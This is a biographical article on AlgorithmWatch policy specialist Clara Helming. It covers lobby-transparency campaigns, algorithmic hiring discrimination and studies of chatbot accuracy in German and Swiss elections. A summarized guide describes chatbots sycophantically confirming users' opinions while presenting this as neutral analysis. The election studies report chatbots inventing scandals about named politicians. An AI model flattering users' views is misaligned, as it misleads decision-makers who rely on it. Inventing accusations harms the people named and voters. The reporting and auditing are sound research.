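# Clara Helming: career and work at AlgorithmWatch

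## Education, earlier posts and role at AlgorithmWatch

Clara Helming is a German policy specialist at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that studies how automated systems affect people's rights. She advocates for changes to laws and public policy through research, campaigns and talks with decision-makers. Her work covers automated systems in the workplace and the algorithms and chatbots that shape public debate. Before joining AlgorithmWatch, she ran campaigns for abgeordnetenwatch.de, a German group that wants more openness in politics, and before that she worked in commercial lobbying.

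AlgorithmWatch says it wants algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) to strengthen justice, human rights, democracy and sustainability, not weaken them. Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp co-founded the organisation in 2017, according to an AlgorithmWatch press release. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithm Watch (AlgorithmWatch)*, a directory entry, names two more founders, Lorena Jaume-Palasí and Katharina Anna Zweig.

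The organisation works on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, prepare or recommend decisions about people, whether or not anyone calls the software AI. A program that ranks job applications counts as ADM even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Civic Tech Field Guide entry similarly includes processes that "predict or prescribe human action" along with those that decide automatically. The broad definition matters in practice because a simple scoring formula can deprive someone of a job just as a neural network can.

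Two European Union laws form the legal background. The AI Act of 2024 bases duties on the risk posed by an AI model or a use of AI. The Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and requires the largest to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society.

Little has been published about Helming, and nearly all of it comes from three short biographies. AlgorithmWatch's *Clara Helming* is her undated staff page. Berlin Science Week's *Clara Helming* is a 2024 speaker biography for a festival where she appeared as a moderator. The Org's *Clara Helming*, the longest of the three, is an undated profile on a website that collects staff profiles and organisation charts. It supplies most of the detail and all of the dates, but gives no sources.

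### Education and first jobs

All three biographies list Helming's master's degree in political science from Leipzig University. Only The Org mentions a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Bremen, a semester abroad at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and a project management certificate from a private company. None of the three gives a year for any of these, or the subject of a thesis.

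According to the same profile, her first jobs were an internship in the campaigns department of Oxfam Deutschland, the German branch of the anti-poverty charity, and research at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation that publishes policy studies. The research dealt with how Asia is perceived in German politics. No document from the foundation has been found to confirm this research.

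The Org also lists her as a campaign manager at the University of Göttingen, in charge of communications and fundraising for Forum Wissen ("knowledge forum"). The University of Göttingen's *Forum Wissen* describes it as a museum that opens the university's academic collections to the public while researchers and students continue to work with the objects. It opened in 2022, according to idw's *Wie wirkt Wissenschaftskommunikation*, an event notice from a German science news service. If Helming did this work before 2021, as the order of the profile suggests, she was promoting a museum that had not yet opened, which would explain the fundraising. This post, too, lacks first-hand confirmation.

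Helming's work at a public affairs agency is better documented. AlgorithmWatch states that she worked "in corporate lobbying and PR at an international public affairs agency", a firm that clients pay to represent their interests to politicians, officials and the press. Berlin Science Week says she learned PR and lobbying there. Only The Org names the firm, APCO Worldwide, and her position, associate consultant, with duties in public affairs and media relations for international clients. The other two descriptions are consistent with APCO but don't confirm it. No source names her clients or the issues she worked on.

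### Head of campaigning at abgeordnetenwatch.de

She next worked for abgeordnetenwatch.de (roughly "keeping watch on members of parliament"), which wanted the public to be able to see lobbying. The site belongs to Parlamentwatch e.V., a donation-funded association. Since 2004 people have used the site to put public questions to members of the Bundestag (the German federal parliament), the European Parliament and the state parliaments. It also shows how members vote and what paid work they do on the side, and its staff investigate lobbying and party donations. This account comes from the association's own entry in the official register of lobbyists, Deutscher Bundestag's *Parlamentwatch e.V* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's staff page calls the group an anti-corruption organisation.

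AlgorithmWatch is a small lobby. According to its register entry, it spent between €100,001 and €110,000 on political advocacy in 2025 and had the equivalent of 1.4 full-time staff working on it. Those figures date from well after Helming's time, but they give an idea of the scale on which such a group operates. Much of its influence has to come from publicity. It starts petitions, runs campaigns and writes to politicians directly.

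Helming was head of campaigning, as AlgorithmWatch and Berlin Science Week confirm. The Org dates the post from January 2021 to August 2022 and lists her subjects as transparency, freedom of information, open data and lobby regulation. One dated document from that period carries her name and shows what the job involved.

On 1 December 2021, three parties had just agreed to form a government under Olaf Scholz. In *Ihre Gespräche mit Interessensvertreter:innen* ("Your conversations with representatives of interest groups"), Helming (2021) congratulated the incoming chancellor and asked him to publish every contact lobbyists had with him and his staff, from his first day in office. She also asked him to support a law requiring all contacts between lobbyists and politicians to be disclosed in the lobby register. Helming sent the same text, with the job titles changed, to Steffi Lemke, the incoming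 environment minister. She signed both letters on behalf of the group, with her name followed by "and the team of abgeordnetenwatch.de".

In her case to Scholz, Helming wrote that exchange with interest groups is important in a democracy but should not happen in secret. The new coalition had already promised a "lobby footprint", a record of the outside influence on a piece of legislation. She called it a good first step but said it would miss lobbying on decisions that never become a bill. It was also unclear, she said, whether the government meant to publish meetings at all. She argued that two recent scandals, one over commissions on deals for protective masks during the pandemic and one over ties between German politicians and Azerbaijan, had badly damaged public trust, and that a new government had the chance to start afresh.

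A minister can ignore a voluntary request, which is presumably why the letter also demanded legislation. A compulsory lobby register for the Bundestag and the federal government took effect in January 2022, a month after the letters, and Parlamentwatch made its first entry on 27 January. Lawmakers reformed the register in 2024, and from 1 June that year the cabinet also introduced a footprint for "essential" lobbying influence on draft laws. Yet in its July 2026 entry, Parlamentwatch still asks for the central item in Helming's letter and complains that the register does not reveal who talks to whom about what. The Bundestag publishes these entries, but the associations write them, so this is the view of a campaigner with a stake in the matter. No source records whether the letters contributed to the reforms.

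The group's other large campaign in those years was for a federal transparency law. Germany's Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents from the federal administration. Campaigners wanted to also require public bodies to publish information without being asked, and an alliance of civil-society organisations drafted a bill to that end. The alliance put the draft online for public comment from 7 June to 8 July 2022. Mehr Demokratie's evaluation, *Auswertung der Beteiligungsphase bei der Erstellung eines zivilgesellschaftlichen Gesetzentwurfes für ein Bundestransparenzgesetz*, counted 370 comments from only 47 participants. The alliance adopted 94 in full and rejected 161 for political reasons. Another 74 were requests for things already in the draft, and the remaining 41 were questions or discussion among the participants. According to the evaluation, the participants made the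 text clearer and legally tighter.

In a factsheet on the finished proposal, Netzwerk Recherche (2022), an association of investigative journalists, lists abgeordnetenwatch among the supporters, alongside LobbyControl, Wikimedia Deutschland and the German journalists' union. The draft would have covered certain companies as well as the administration, because the state hands many of its tasks to private firms.

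Helming may have worked on the bill, since the comment period fell within her time as head of campaigning and freedom of information was one of her subjects. But neither document names her, and the factsheet dates from October 2022, about two months after she left, according to The Org. The alliance's campaign has not succeeded so far. According to the German Bundestag's register entry, the present coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats has dropped its predecessor's plan for a transparency law and intends to develop the existing act instead.

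### The post at AlgorithmWatch

According to The Org, Helming joined AlgorithmWatch in April 2023. If that is right, no source records a post for the roughly seven months after she left abgeordnetenwatch.de. The start date fits what else is known, including a talk she gave in November 2023 on discrimination by automated systems in the workplace.

Helming was Senior Advocacy & Policy Manager in 2023 and 2024. Berlin Science Week used that title in 2024, and it also appears on her undated staff page. In March 2026, the staff list in AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources* gave her title as Senior Policy Manager and listed her as on leave. The change is hard to date because the shorter title also appears in the byline of a 2024 article, *10 Questions about AI and elections* (Helming and Marsh), and websites often update bylines later. The change may not mean much, since none of the 27 people on the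 2026 list has "advocacy" in their title and the organisation could have stopped using the word. Helming is one of four people on the list with "policy" in their titles, along with the head of policy, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann. The list has separate staff for campaigns, which she had led at her previous employer.

Helming does not seem to have explained publicly, in an interview or elsewhere, how she came to work on digital rights and anti-discrimination. Her earlier posts explain part of the move. She had learned lobbying at an agency and then campaigned for politicians to disclose their contacts with lobbyists, which gave her useful skills for an organisation that asks companies and authorities to disclose how their software works. But none of her recorded posts before 2023 dealt with discrimination, working conditions or algorithms, so she appears to have taken up those subjects at AlgorithmWatch.

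The staff page defines her two fields as "ADM in the workplace and ADM in the public sphere". The second appears to mean public debate rather than software in public offices. The article listed under her name on that page is the one about AI and elections, and Berlin Science Week's 2024 biography introduced her as an expert on the effects of algorithms and AI on public opinion and democracy. According to that biography, she has overseen several AlgorithmWatch investigations on the subject. It does not name them, but the organisation's work in those years included one on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

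*Our Approach*, an undated statement of method by AlgorithmWatch, divides the organisation's work into three topics. Helming's fields, the workplace and public debate, fall under two of them. The workplace belongs to fundamental rights, together with education, policing and social benefits. The organisation wants people in these areas to be able to understand a decision that an algorithm has influenced, and to have access to justice if they believe it discriminated against them. Public debate belongs to society and democracy, which covers social media feeds, deepfakes and chatbots built into search engines. The third topic, the market power and environmental impact of the AI industry, is not part of her brief as the staff page describes it.

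AlgorithmWatch calls its method evidence-based advocacy. Researchers and journalists first establish how a system affects people, through scientific studies, investigative reporting or policy analysis. The organisation then uses their findings to develop recommendations on how to govern the technology, which it presents to politicians through policy work and to the public through campaigns and educational formats. Basing its demands on research is meant to give them authority, but it also means that a weak study would weaken the recommendation built on it.

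Her most recent dated publication, from July 2026, shows the middle stage of that process. *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots & demokratische Entscheidungsträger\*innen* (Loi, Marsh and Helming, 2026) is a guide for politicians, officials and their staff who use chatbots. Michele Loi, a senior research adviser at AlgorithmWatch, and Oliver Marsh, its head of tech research, work in research, while Helming works in policy. The guide has no record of who wrote which part. It covers the background work that precedes a decision, such as finding arguments for a position, researching options or drafting a bill, and largely leaves aside speeches and guest articles.

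Most existing rules for officials ask that a human check the chatbot's output and take responsibility for it. Loi and colleagues ask what such a check should consist of once the obvious errors are gone, and they describe three kinds of influence that an ordinary proofreading would miss:

- **Sycophancy.** A chatbot tends to confirm the opinion it detects in a question, and to present the result as neutral analysis. The suggested check is a "swap test": give the chatbot a similar prompt with a different emphasis or audience, and see whether its recommendations change substantially.
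- **Opaque weighting of sources.** A chatbot may rate the same position differently depending on who holds it, and often presents information from institutions as neutral fact. Users should have the argument assessed again without its source, and ask themselves what evidence they would need to accept it.
- **Convergence.** Several colleagues who consult a chatbot separately may get much the same answer, and mistake this for independent agreement. The guide tells them to treat the similarity as a shared influence and to compare the prompts they used.

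The recommended procedure has seven steps. An office first asks whether the chatbot could affect a substantive decision. Extracting figures from a document, for instance, needs no special care. The office then names one person to be responsible for the chatbot's use and another to review it, and makes sure both know the risks. The first person questions the output and records what they accepted, what they doubted and whether they considered another way of framing the problem. The reviewer checks that record and can send the work back. At the end, the team discusses what went wrong and which checks helped.

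All this takes time, and political offices are usually short of it. Loi and colleagues anticipate this objection but insist that the review is part of the work even under pressure. They also warn of reviewers who approve things without checking them or lack the expertise to judge them. It is unclear whether a busy ministry would keep to such a routine, and the guide does not report a trial of it. The guide also does not measure how often the three kinds of influence occur, and cites separate AlgorithmWatch research as its basis. Loi and colleagues ask politicians and officials for feedback to help adapt the guide to practice.

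They also concede that nobody knows how widely decision-makers use chatbots in this way. Their one named example is Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he uses an AI for up to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch sent the federal ministries requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that Helming's previous employer had wanted strengthened. The ministries had not answered when the guide came out.

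## Discrimination by automated systems at work

On 10 November 2023, Helming spoke at a Gelbe Hand conference in Berlin on AI and racist discrimination at work. Gelbe Hand ("Yellow Hand") is a German trade union association against racism and right-wing extremism. The youth organisation of the German Trade Union Confederation founded it in 1986, according to its *In support of solidarity and diversity*. It offers lectures, workshops and teaching material to works councils (elected bodies that represent employees in German companies), shop stewards and vocational schools.

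Gelbe Hand's programme *Künstliche Intelligenz und rassistische Diskriminierung in der Arbeitswelt* (2023) scheduled Helming for a 45-minute session on where the dangers of discrimination lie. It also listed her in the closing discussion, alongside works council members from DHL and an engineering firm. The organisers wanted an audience of people active in workplaces, and cited the legal provision that gives works council members time off for training. Some of her listeners could therefore expect to negotiate over automated systems at work.

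### The argument of the talk

The public record of the talk is her slides, which are mostly keywords. In *Automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme und Diskriminierung?* ("Automated decision-making systems and discrimination?"), Helming (2023) put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks and described it as the automation of decisions with software. She limited the subject to systems that people use to make decisions about other people, or to generate content that influences such decisions. This excludes conveyor belts, weather forecasts and spellcheckers.

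She said that racist AI arises "through people" and that technology is never neutral. She then listed four causes of discriminatory results: the data, the goals, the mathematical model and the way people apply the system. The slides don't explain these causes, but one hiring tool can illustrate all four. Suppose a haulage company buys software that scores every job applicant from 0 to 100. The company and all the figures that follow are invented.

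The developers train the software on the company's past decisions. Its recruiters used to invite 20 of every 100 applicants with German names to an interview, but only 10 of every 100 equally qualified applicants with Turkish names. The software learns to imitate the recruiters. Deleting the names from the data may not help, because a postcode or a language listed on the CV can reveal much the same information. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student paper on EU law, calls this proxy discrimination, meaning that the system uses apparently neutral data that correlate strongly with a protected trait.

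The goal set for the software can do harm even when the data are accurate. The company asks the software to favour people who are likely to stay for three years. In the past, 70% of employees with German names stayed that long and 50% of those with Turkish names, mainly because the company gave the second group more temporary contracts. The prediction that applicants with Turkish names are less likely to stay may be correct, but using it penalises them for how the company treated earlier employees.

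The model is the formula that turns a CV into a score. Here it deducts one point for every month without a job. An applicant who waited ten months for the authorities to recognise a foreign qualification loses ten points, even if the gap is unrelated to how well they would do the job. The CV is accurate, but the designers chose a formula that ignores the reason for the gap.

The last of the four is application, or how people use the system. The vendor advises recruiters to read every application that scores above 50, which would include 60% of applicants with German names and 54% of those with Turkish names. The recruiters are short of time, so they read only applications that score above 80, which include 20% of applicants with German names and 10% of those with Turkish names. With the same scores, the higher cutoff makes applicants with Turkish names half as likely as those with German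 names to reach a human reader, compared with 90% as likely under the vendor's advice.

Helming wrote below the four causes that social problems have no technical solutions. She then gave examples, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. (Her slide calls it the "Kindergeldskandal", or child benefit scandal, but the payments were for childcare.) Deman recounts that in 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm to detect errors and fraud in applications for the benefit. It used nationality as a risk factor, so people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some families fell into poverty, and some parents lost custody of their children. Because the system was opaque, families could not understand the decisions or exercise their legal rights.

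Although the case comes from public administration rather than a workplace, it fits her argument. Removing nationality from the formula would have dealt with one cause, but it would not have given a wrongly accused parent an explanation or a way to object.

Helming did not conclude that people should do without such systems. Her slides answer that question with a yes, provided that the systems benefit everyone. She described algorithms and AI as tools that people develop and use, and not as ends in themselves or a force of nature. As remedies she listed transparency, traceability (whether people can follow how a result came about) and accountability. A separate slide, headed with the right of co-determination and an exclamation mark, has four questions for employees to ask before a company automates a decision:

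- Which decisions are to be automated, and why?
- Who benefits from this, and who is put at a disadvantage?
- Who bears the responsibility?
- Is there a way to object or to ask questions?

None of them requires programming knowledge, which suited the audience. The first also allows the answer that people should keep making a particular decision. At the haulage company, it would have brought up the three-year goal, and with it the temporary contracts, before anyone bought the software.

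### FINDHR and the limits of technical methods

AlgorithmWatch has itself worked on technical remedies. Its Swiss branch, AlgorithmWatch CH, was a partner in FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in hiring software that ran from November 2022 to January 2026. Universities, a Max Planck institute, civil-society groups and companies such as the recruitment firm Randstad also took part. AlgorithmWatch CH lists Moira Daviet as its project manager, and no source found so far mentions a role for Helming.

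According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* (2022), a project page with later updates, the partners wrote a software package for checking and improving the fairness of recommendations. They also produced guides for developers, auditors and employers, and a set of artificial CVs based on anonymised ones that 1,100 people had donated. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) explains that most datasets in research on hiring algorithms are not public because CVs contain sensitive information. The University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026) describes ranking methods that Clara Rus developed there, with a particular focus on candidates who belong to several minority groups. A tool can treat women and migrants each fairly on average and still rank migrant women too low.

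Technical methods are good at finding unequal treatment. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a test that uses real CVs without names. The researchers add one line at the top, either a name or an explicit statement of a trait, and leave the rest unchanged. If the score consistently changes with the added line, the applicant's qualifications can hardly be the cause.

An employer can also use tests of this kind to choose between products. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compares models on artificial profiles, including "twins" that differ only in a demographic trait. In languages with grammatical gender, changing a profile's gender affected some models much more than others of similar size. The study also found that a model can be fair and still produce good matches. Some discrimination therefore has a technical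 remedy, perhaps simply buying a different model.

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a study of fairness methods and EU law, describes three points at which developers can intervene. They can alter the data before training, make fairness one of the aims of the training, or adjust the finished system's output. In the haulage company, they could stop the software from copying the old recruiters' preferences and change how it treats gaps in a CV, but they could not undo the temporary contracts or give the recruiters more time to read. Changing the software does not always work either. AlgorithmWatch CH cites a recruitment system, reportedly developed by Amazon, that filtered out women's CVs during testing. Attempts to correct it apparently failed, and Amazon says it ended the project before using the software.

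Deciding what would count as fair is a harder problem. Deman describes two common measures: statistical parity, which requires a tool to select the same share of each group, and equalized odds, which requires it to make each type of error at the same rate in every group. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of 100 applicants in one group hold the required licence, but only 20 of 100 in another, where many have foreign licences that the authorities do not recognise. A tool that invites exactly the licence holders satisfies equalized odds but fails statistical parity, since it invites twice as many people from the first group. Software can enforce either rule, but somebody has to choose between them, and neither changes which licences the authorities recognise. Meding notes that some fairness measures are mathematically incompatible, and that a company can pick whichever one makes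 its system look fair.

FINDHR's conclusion is close to Helming's. In AlgorithmWatch CH's *Discrimination through AI hiring tools*, Daviet says that algorithmic discrimination "cannot be solved through technical solutions alone". Without the word "alone", the claim on Helming's slide is too strong, because a method that stops a program from marking down Turkish names solves part of a social problem. But a slide has little room for qualifications, so Helming and Daviet may not disagree.

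The project also interviewed people from underrepresented groups in seven European countries. Many had received nothing but automated rejections, often outside working hours, and doubted that anyone had read their applications. A rejection outside working hours suggests automation but doesn't prove discrimination, so the interviews cannot show how often the software was at fault. Some people had also begun to alter their applications to suit a system they could not see, an effect that a test of rankings would miss. They had changed the spelling of their names to sound "more Western" or retouched their photos to look younger or older.

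### Co-determination

Co-determination is the legal right of German employees to take part in certain company decisions through an elected works council. AlgorithmWatch had promoted it as an answer to workplace software before Helming's talk. In its March 2023 press release *New study on AI in the workplace*, study co-author Anne Mollen said that employees without insight into these systems often remain powerless. The study recommended involving employees from the planning of a system through to its use, and giving them access to machine-learning experts.

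AlgorithmWatch's *Managed by the algorithm*, an undated explainer, sets out the organisation's position in more detail. It lists Helming as the contact for the subject, not as the author. Besides sorting CVs, software may set shifts, predict which employees are about to quit or suggest whom to dismiss in a mass layoff. AlgorithmWatch warns that historical data can carry old inequalities, such as the gender pay gap, into new decisions. It wants public and private employers to assess systematically how a system affects people and their rights. It also wants employees to have a say in whether their company uses a system, and a right to object in case of doubt.

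AlgorithmWatch concedes that the existing tools are rarely used. Germany's Works Constitution Act allows employees and their representatives to request information about a company's IT systems. In principle this covers software that analyses staff, but there are few precedents. Works councils also need new skills. Mitbestimmungspraxis (2024), a German publication series on co-determination, advises them to go beyond their usual routines for IT and examine what each AI system is for.

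This approach is weaker in hiring, because rejected applicants can't vote for the works council but depend on it to speak up for them. At companies without a council, employees have no such body to put Helming's four questions to management. Platform workers, such as those who take jobs through an app, lack even basic co-determination, according to AlgorithmWatch. These people have to rely on legislation.

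### The AI Act's rules on employment

The text of Helming's slides does not mention the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time, and no source found so far quotes her on its employment rules. The Act classes software for recruiting or selecting staff as high-risk, the most heavily regulated category it permits. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* also lists promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring as high-risk uses. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that not every AI system in a personnel department is high-risk.

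Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to Meding, the provider must look for and reduce risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps against any it finds. It must also document its tests, enable human oversight and give the employer enough information to interpret the results. Public bodies must in certain cases assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. On Meding's reading, private employers do not have to do this, so the Act falls short of what AlgorithmWatch asks for.

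None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the employment uses on the list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the vendor of the haulage company's tool sells the first copy in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the model to new customers without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

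The amendments also make it easier to look for discrimination. To check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group, someone usually has to know who belongs to it, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Employers that use the systems may now do so too, but only if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough and other strict conditions are met. FINDHR's artificial CVs could therefore reduce the need for the exception. The new provision does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

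Legal scholars have recently argued that the Act gives incomplete protection against discrimination. Meding argues that its main rules on bias concern the data that go into a system, and that it regulates biased results directly only where a system keeps learning after its release. He also thinks the rules tend to overlook design choices. Of Helming's four causes, then, the Act deals most directly with the data. The duty to manage risks could extend to the goals and the model, but it is much less specific. The provider may also not know how a particular employer will use the scores. Deman similarly concludes that the Act, as a product-safety law, can reduce technical bias but is ill-suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense.

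For that, both point to older EU law, which already applies to decisions made with software. It prohibits treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as ethnic origin, whether or not anyone intended to. It also covers apparently neutral criteria that disadvantage a group, but an employer can defend such criteria by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means. The haulage company might try that defence for its three-year goal. According to Meding, it is still unclear whether the EU's highest court recognises discrimination that arises only from a combination of traits, the kind FINDHR concentrated on.

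## Chatbots and false election information

On 8 October 2023 the German states of Bavaria and Hesse elected new parliaments, and two weeks later Switzerland held its federal elections. Microsoft had released Bing Chat that February, so these were among the first elections in either country that voters could ask it about. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates influential algorithms, investigated its answers. Helming contributed to the investigation and later spoke about it publicly.

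Bing Chat answered questions directly, whereas a conventional search engine lists links. It ran a search, took passages from the pages it found and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to turn them into a single answer with links to the sources. Computer scientists call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search supplies current information, but the model still chooses words by probability, so its answer can be wrong even when the source page is correct.

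### The Bing Chat investigation

The questions came from a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers, computer scientists and journalists from public broadcasters, according to *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* by Romano, Angius and colleagues. The researchers turned the suggestions into templates with gaps for a party, candidate or topic, and native speakers translated them, which produced 3,515 questions. Some were basic questions about how to vote or who was running. Others were about a party's position or which party the chatbot would recommend. A separate group concerned Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy prime minister and leader of the party Freie Wähler ("Free Voters"). That August, the media had reported allegations that he distributed an antisemitic leaflet at school decades earlier.

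From 21 August to 2 October 2023, automated browsers put the questions to Bing Chat. They had no search history, used internet addresses in Germany or Switzerland, and left the chatbot on its default setting, "Balanced". Microsoft's defences against automated access kept interrupting the work. The researchers still collected 5,561 pairs of questions and answers in English, German, French and Italian. (The original report, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), gives the number as 5,759.)

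Thirteen raters then judged 1,374 of the answers. They left out Italian because the sample was too small. An answer counted as a factual error if any part of it was false, whether plausible or nonsensical. An answer without errors counted as evasive if it refused the question, changed the subject, objected to the wording or added a disclaimer. All other answers counted as accurate.

| Election | Answers rated | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
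|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 744 | 17% | 51% | 31% |
| Bavaria | 359 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Hesse | 271 | 51% | 16% | 34% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Nearly one answer in three contained an error, or one in two when evasive answers are excluded. The scheme counted a correct answer as evasive if it warned that details might change, so Bing Chat had its facts right in more than the 30% of answers rated accurate. Hesse had the highest share of both accurate answers and errors, because the chatbot evaded fewer questions there. Errors appeared in 20% of the English answers, 37% of the German ones and 24% of the French ones, but another 58% of the French answers were evasive.

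Some errors concerned polls. On 12 September Bing Chat put Freie Wähler at 4%, when forecasts put the party between 12% and 17%, according to the interim findings in AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*. A party needs 5% to enter the Bavarian parliament, so a supporter who believed the figure might have thought voting for it was a waste. Other answers listed the wrong candidates. For Hesse, the chatbot repeatedly named Volker Bouffier as the Christian Democrats' lead candidate, more than a year after he retired from politics. It also got election dates wrong, most clearly in an informal test outside the main sample, when it misdated Liberia's election on the eve of the vote.

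The most serious errors were invented scandals. One answer falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money to promote cannabis legalisation from a lobby group financed by pharmaceutical companies. When asked about Aiwanger's latest scandal, Bing Chat described a leaflet with false claims about COVID-19 vaccination. The actual scandal involved a different leaflet. False statements often came with a link to a news outlet or public body that had reported the matter correctly, which made them seem more credible.

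Answers to the same question could be correct one day and wrong later. The researchers asked 13 times in German who was running in Hesse. The answer included outdated candidates on 21 August, was correct on 24 August, and was wrong again a week later. Only about a fifth of the answers were correct, although the information had been available from the beginning.

The researchers chose which answers to rate and repeated some questions far more often than others, so the 31% does not estimate what the average voter would have seen. Three questions about Switzerland account for 216 of the rated answers, and one of those asked for a prediction of who would be elected to the Swiss government. Most answers had a single rater, with a second consulted only in doubtful cases, so it is hard to know how often two raters would have disagreed. Romano and colleagues also point to the short collection period,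 the uneven sampling of languages and the lack of ratings for the sources that the chatbot cited. The researchers did not observe actual voters. The figures describe the chatbot as it was in autumn 2023. Microsoft renamed it Copilot soon afterwards, and OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4.

The report lists Helming among 22 contributors, 15 of them from AlgorithmWatch, without describing their individual roles. Romano and colleagues thank her in the acknowledgments of the dataset paper but do not list her as an author. Neither publication describes her as having overseen the investigation.

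Helming's role as a spokesperson is clearer. In the press release *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, she said that technology companies had so far created risks for society "without having to fear serious consequences", and that individual users had to separate fact from AI-made fiction on their own. She had made a similar demand for accountability in a talk on workplace software a few weeks earlier. The statistics in the release show that the chatbot was unreliable, but her claim that companies had no serious consequences to fear is a political judgment that the study did not test.

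### Microsoft's reply and the Digital Services Act

Before publishing the interim findings in early October, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft's German branch six of the questions that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that accurate election information was essential for democracy. It said it had already improved Bing Chat by basing answers on the top search results and had corrected some of the examples. It also recommended a stricter setting, "Precise", for sensitive subjects, but the chatbot's home page still defaulted to "Balanced" in December.

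In November the researchers asked the six questions again, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Bing Chat now gave correct poll figures for Bavaria and a correct account of Aiwanger's leaflet. It had earlier recommended four Telegram channels for news about the Swiss elections, three of them extremist or leaning extremist. This time it declined to recommend any, and it answered in English although the question was in German. It still assigned Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons. The researchers asked three times why a particular politician faced corruption allegations, and twice the answer was a made-up story. Some of the new answers cited AlgorithmWatch's own press release about the chatbot's failings.

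AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that little had changed and that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. Their results were more mixed, with answers improving on at least three of the six questions. The test was also too small to yield a new error rate. It does support Matthias Spielkamp's narrower complaint, made in October, that Microsoft had corrected individual answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

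The study's legal argument rests on the DSA. The law applies its strictest duties to search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and the European Commission had put Bing in that class. Microsoft therefore had to assess the "systemic risks" Bing posed, take steps to reduce them and publish regular transparency reports. Article 34 lists negative effects on elections and public debate among these risks. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics argued that the duties also covered the chatbot in Bing. They found that Microsoft's first transparency report for Bing, published on 6 November 2023, mentioned the chatbot once and did not explain how the company planned to protect elections from the chatbot's errors.

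However, the DSA doesn't forbid wrong answers or set a maximum error rate, and the term "systemic risk" has no clear definition. Microsoft could have accepted every figure in the study and still argued that too few voters used the chatbot for the risk to be systemic. It did not answer AlgorithmWatch's question on this point. The law also doesn't apply in Switzerland, the subject of more than half of the rated answers.

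Only the Commission could enforce these duties against Bing. It told AlgorithmWatch that the findings were highly relevant to the DSA and that it reserved the right to take further action. The companies had submitted their first risk assessments in August 2023, but these were still secret, so outsiders could not check whether Microsoft had considered the chatbot.

### The 2024 state elections

AlgorithmWatch repeated the exercise before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg three weeks later. This time it worked with CASM Technology and tested Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, as well as Copilot. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) presented the first results, from 512 questions and 107,021 answers. Marsh wrote that safeguards had improved since 2023 in every case except GPT-3.5, but that the chatbots were still not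 a suitable source of political information.

Google objected to AlgorithmWatch's method of questioning Gemini through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions directly to a model. Ordinary users go through Google's app or website, which can have additional filters. Google said it could not reproduce the answers there, and that Gemini blocked election questions as intended in the company's own tests. Microsoft said it was monitoring the elections to improve Copilot. OpenAI did not reply.

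AlgorithmWatch's second study, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, continued until 30 September and partly confirmed Google's point. It covers 817 questions and 598,717 answers. Through the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. In a web browser, however, Gemini was "extremely effective" at blocking such questions, so most voters would never have seen those errors. AlgorithmWatch asked why Google did not apply the same safeguards to the API, given that other products were starting to use Gemini.

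Technical restrictions prevented the researchers from automating tests of the Gemini and ChatGPT websites, so they could test the models on a large scale only through the API. API results are useful for judging a model but are poor evidence of what voters read. This limitation also applies to the error rates for OpenAI's models, which were about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. Outdated information was a common problem. The models also did badly with a new party, Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, and sometimes invented a different name for it.

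Copilot was easier to study because AlgorithmWatch could test the chatbot itself. The organization reported its early findings to the companies and used the Brandenburg election to see what changed. Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% by the end. Of the answers it still gave, only 5% to 10% had clear factual errors, and 93% included links, mostly to reliable sources. However, it blocked some questions about parties or candidates as rarely as 2% of the time.

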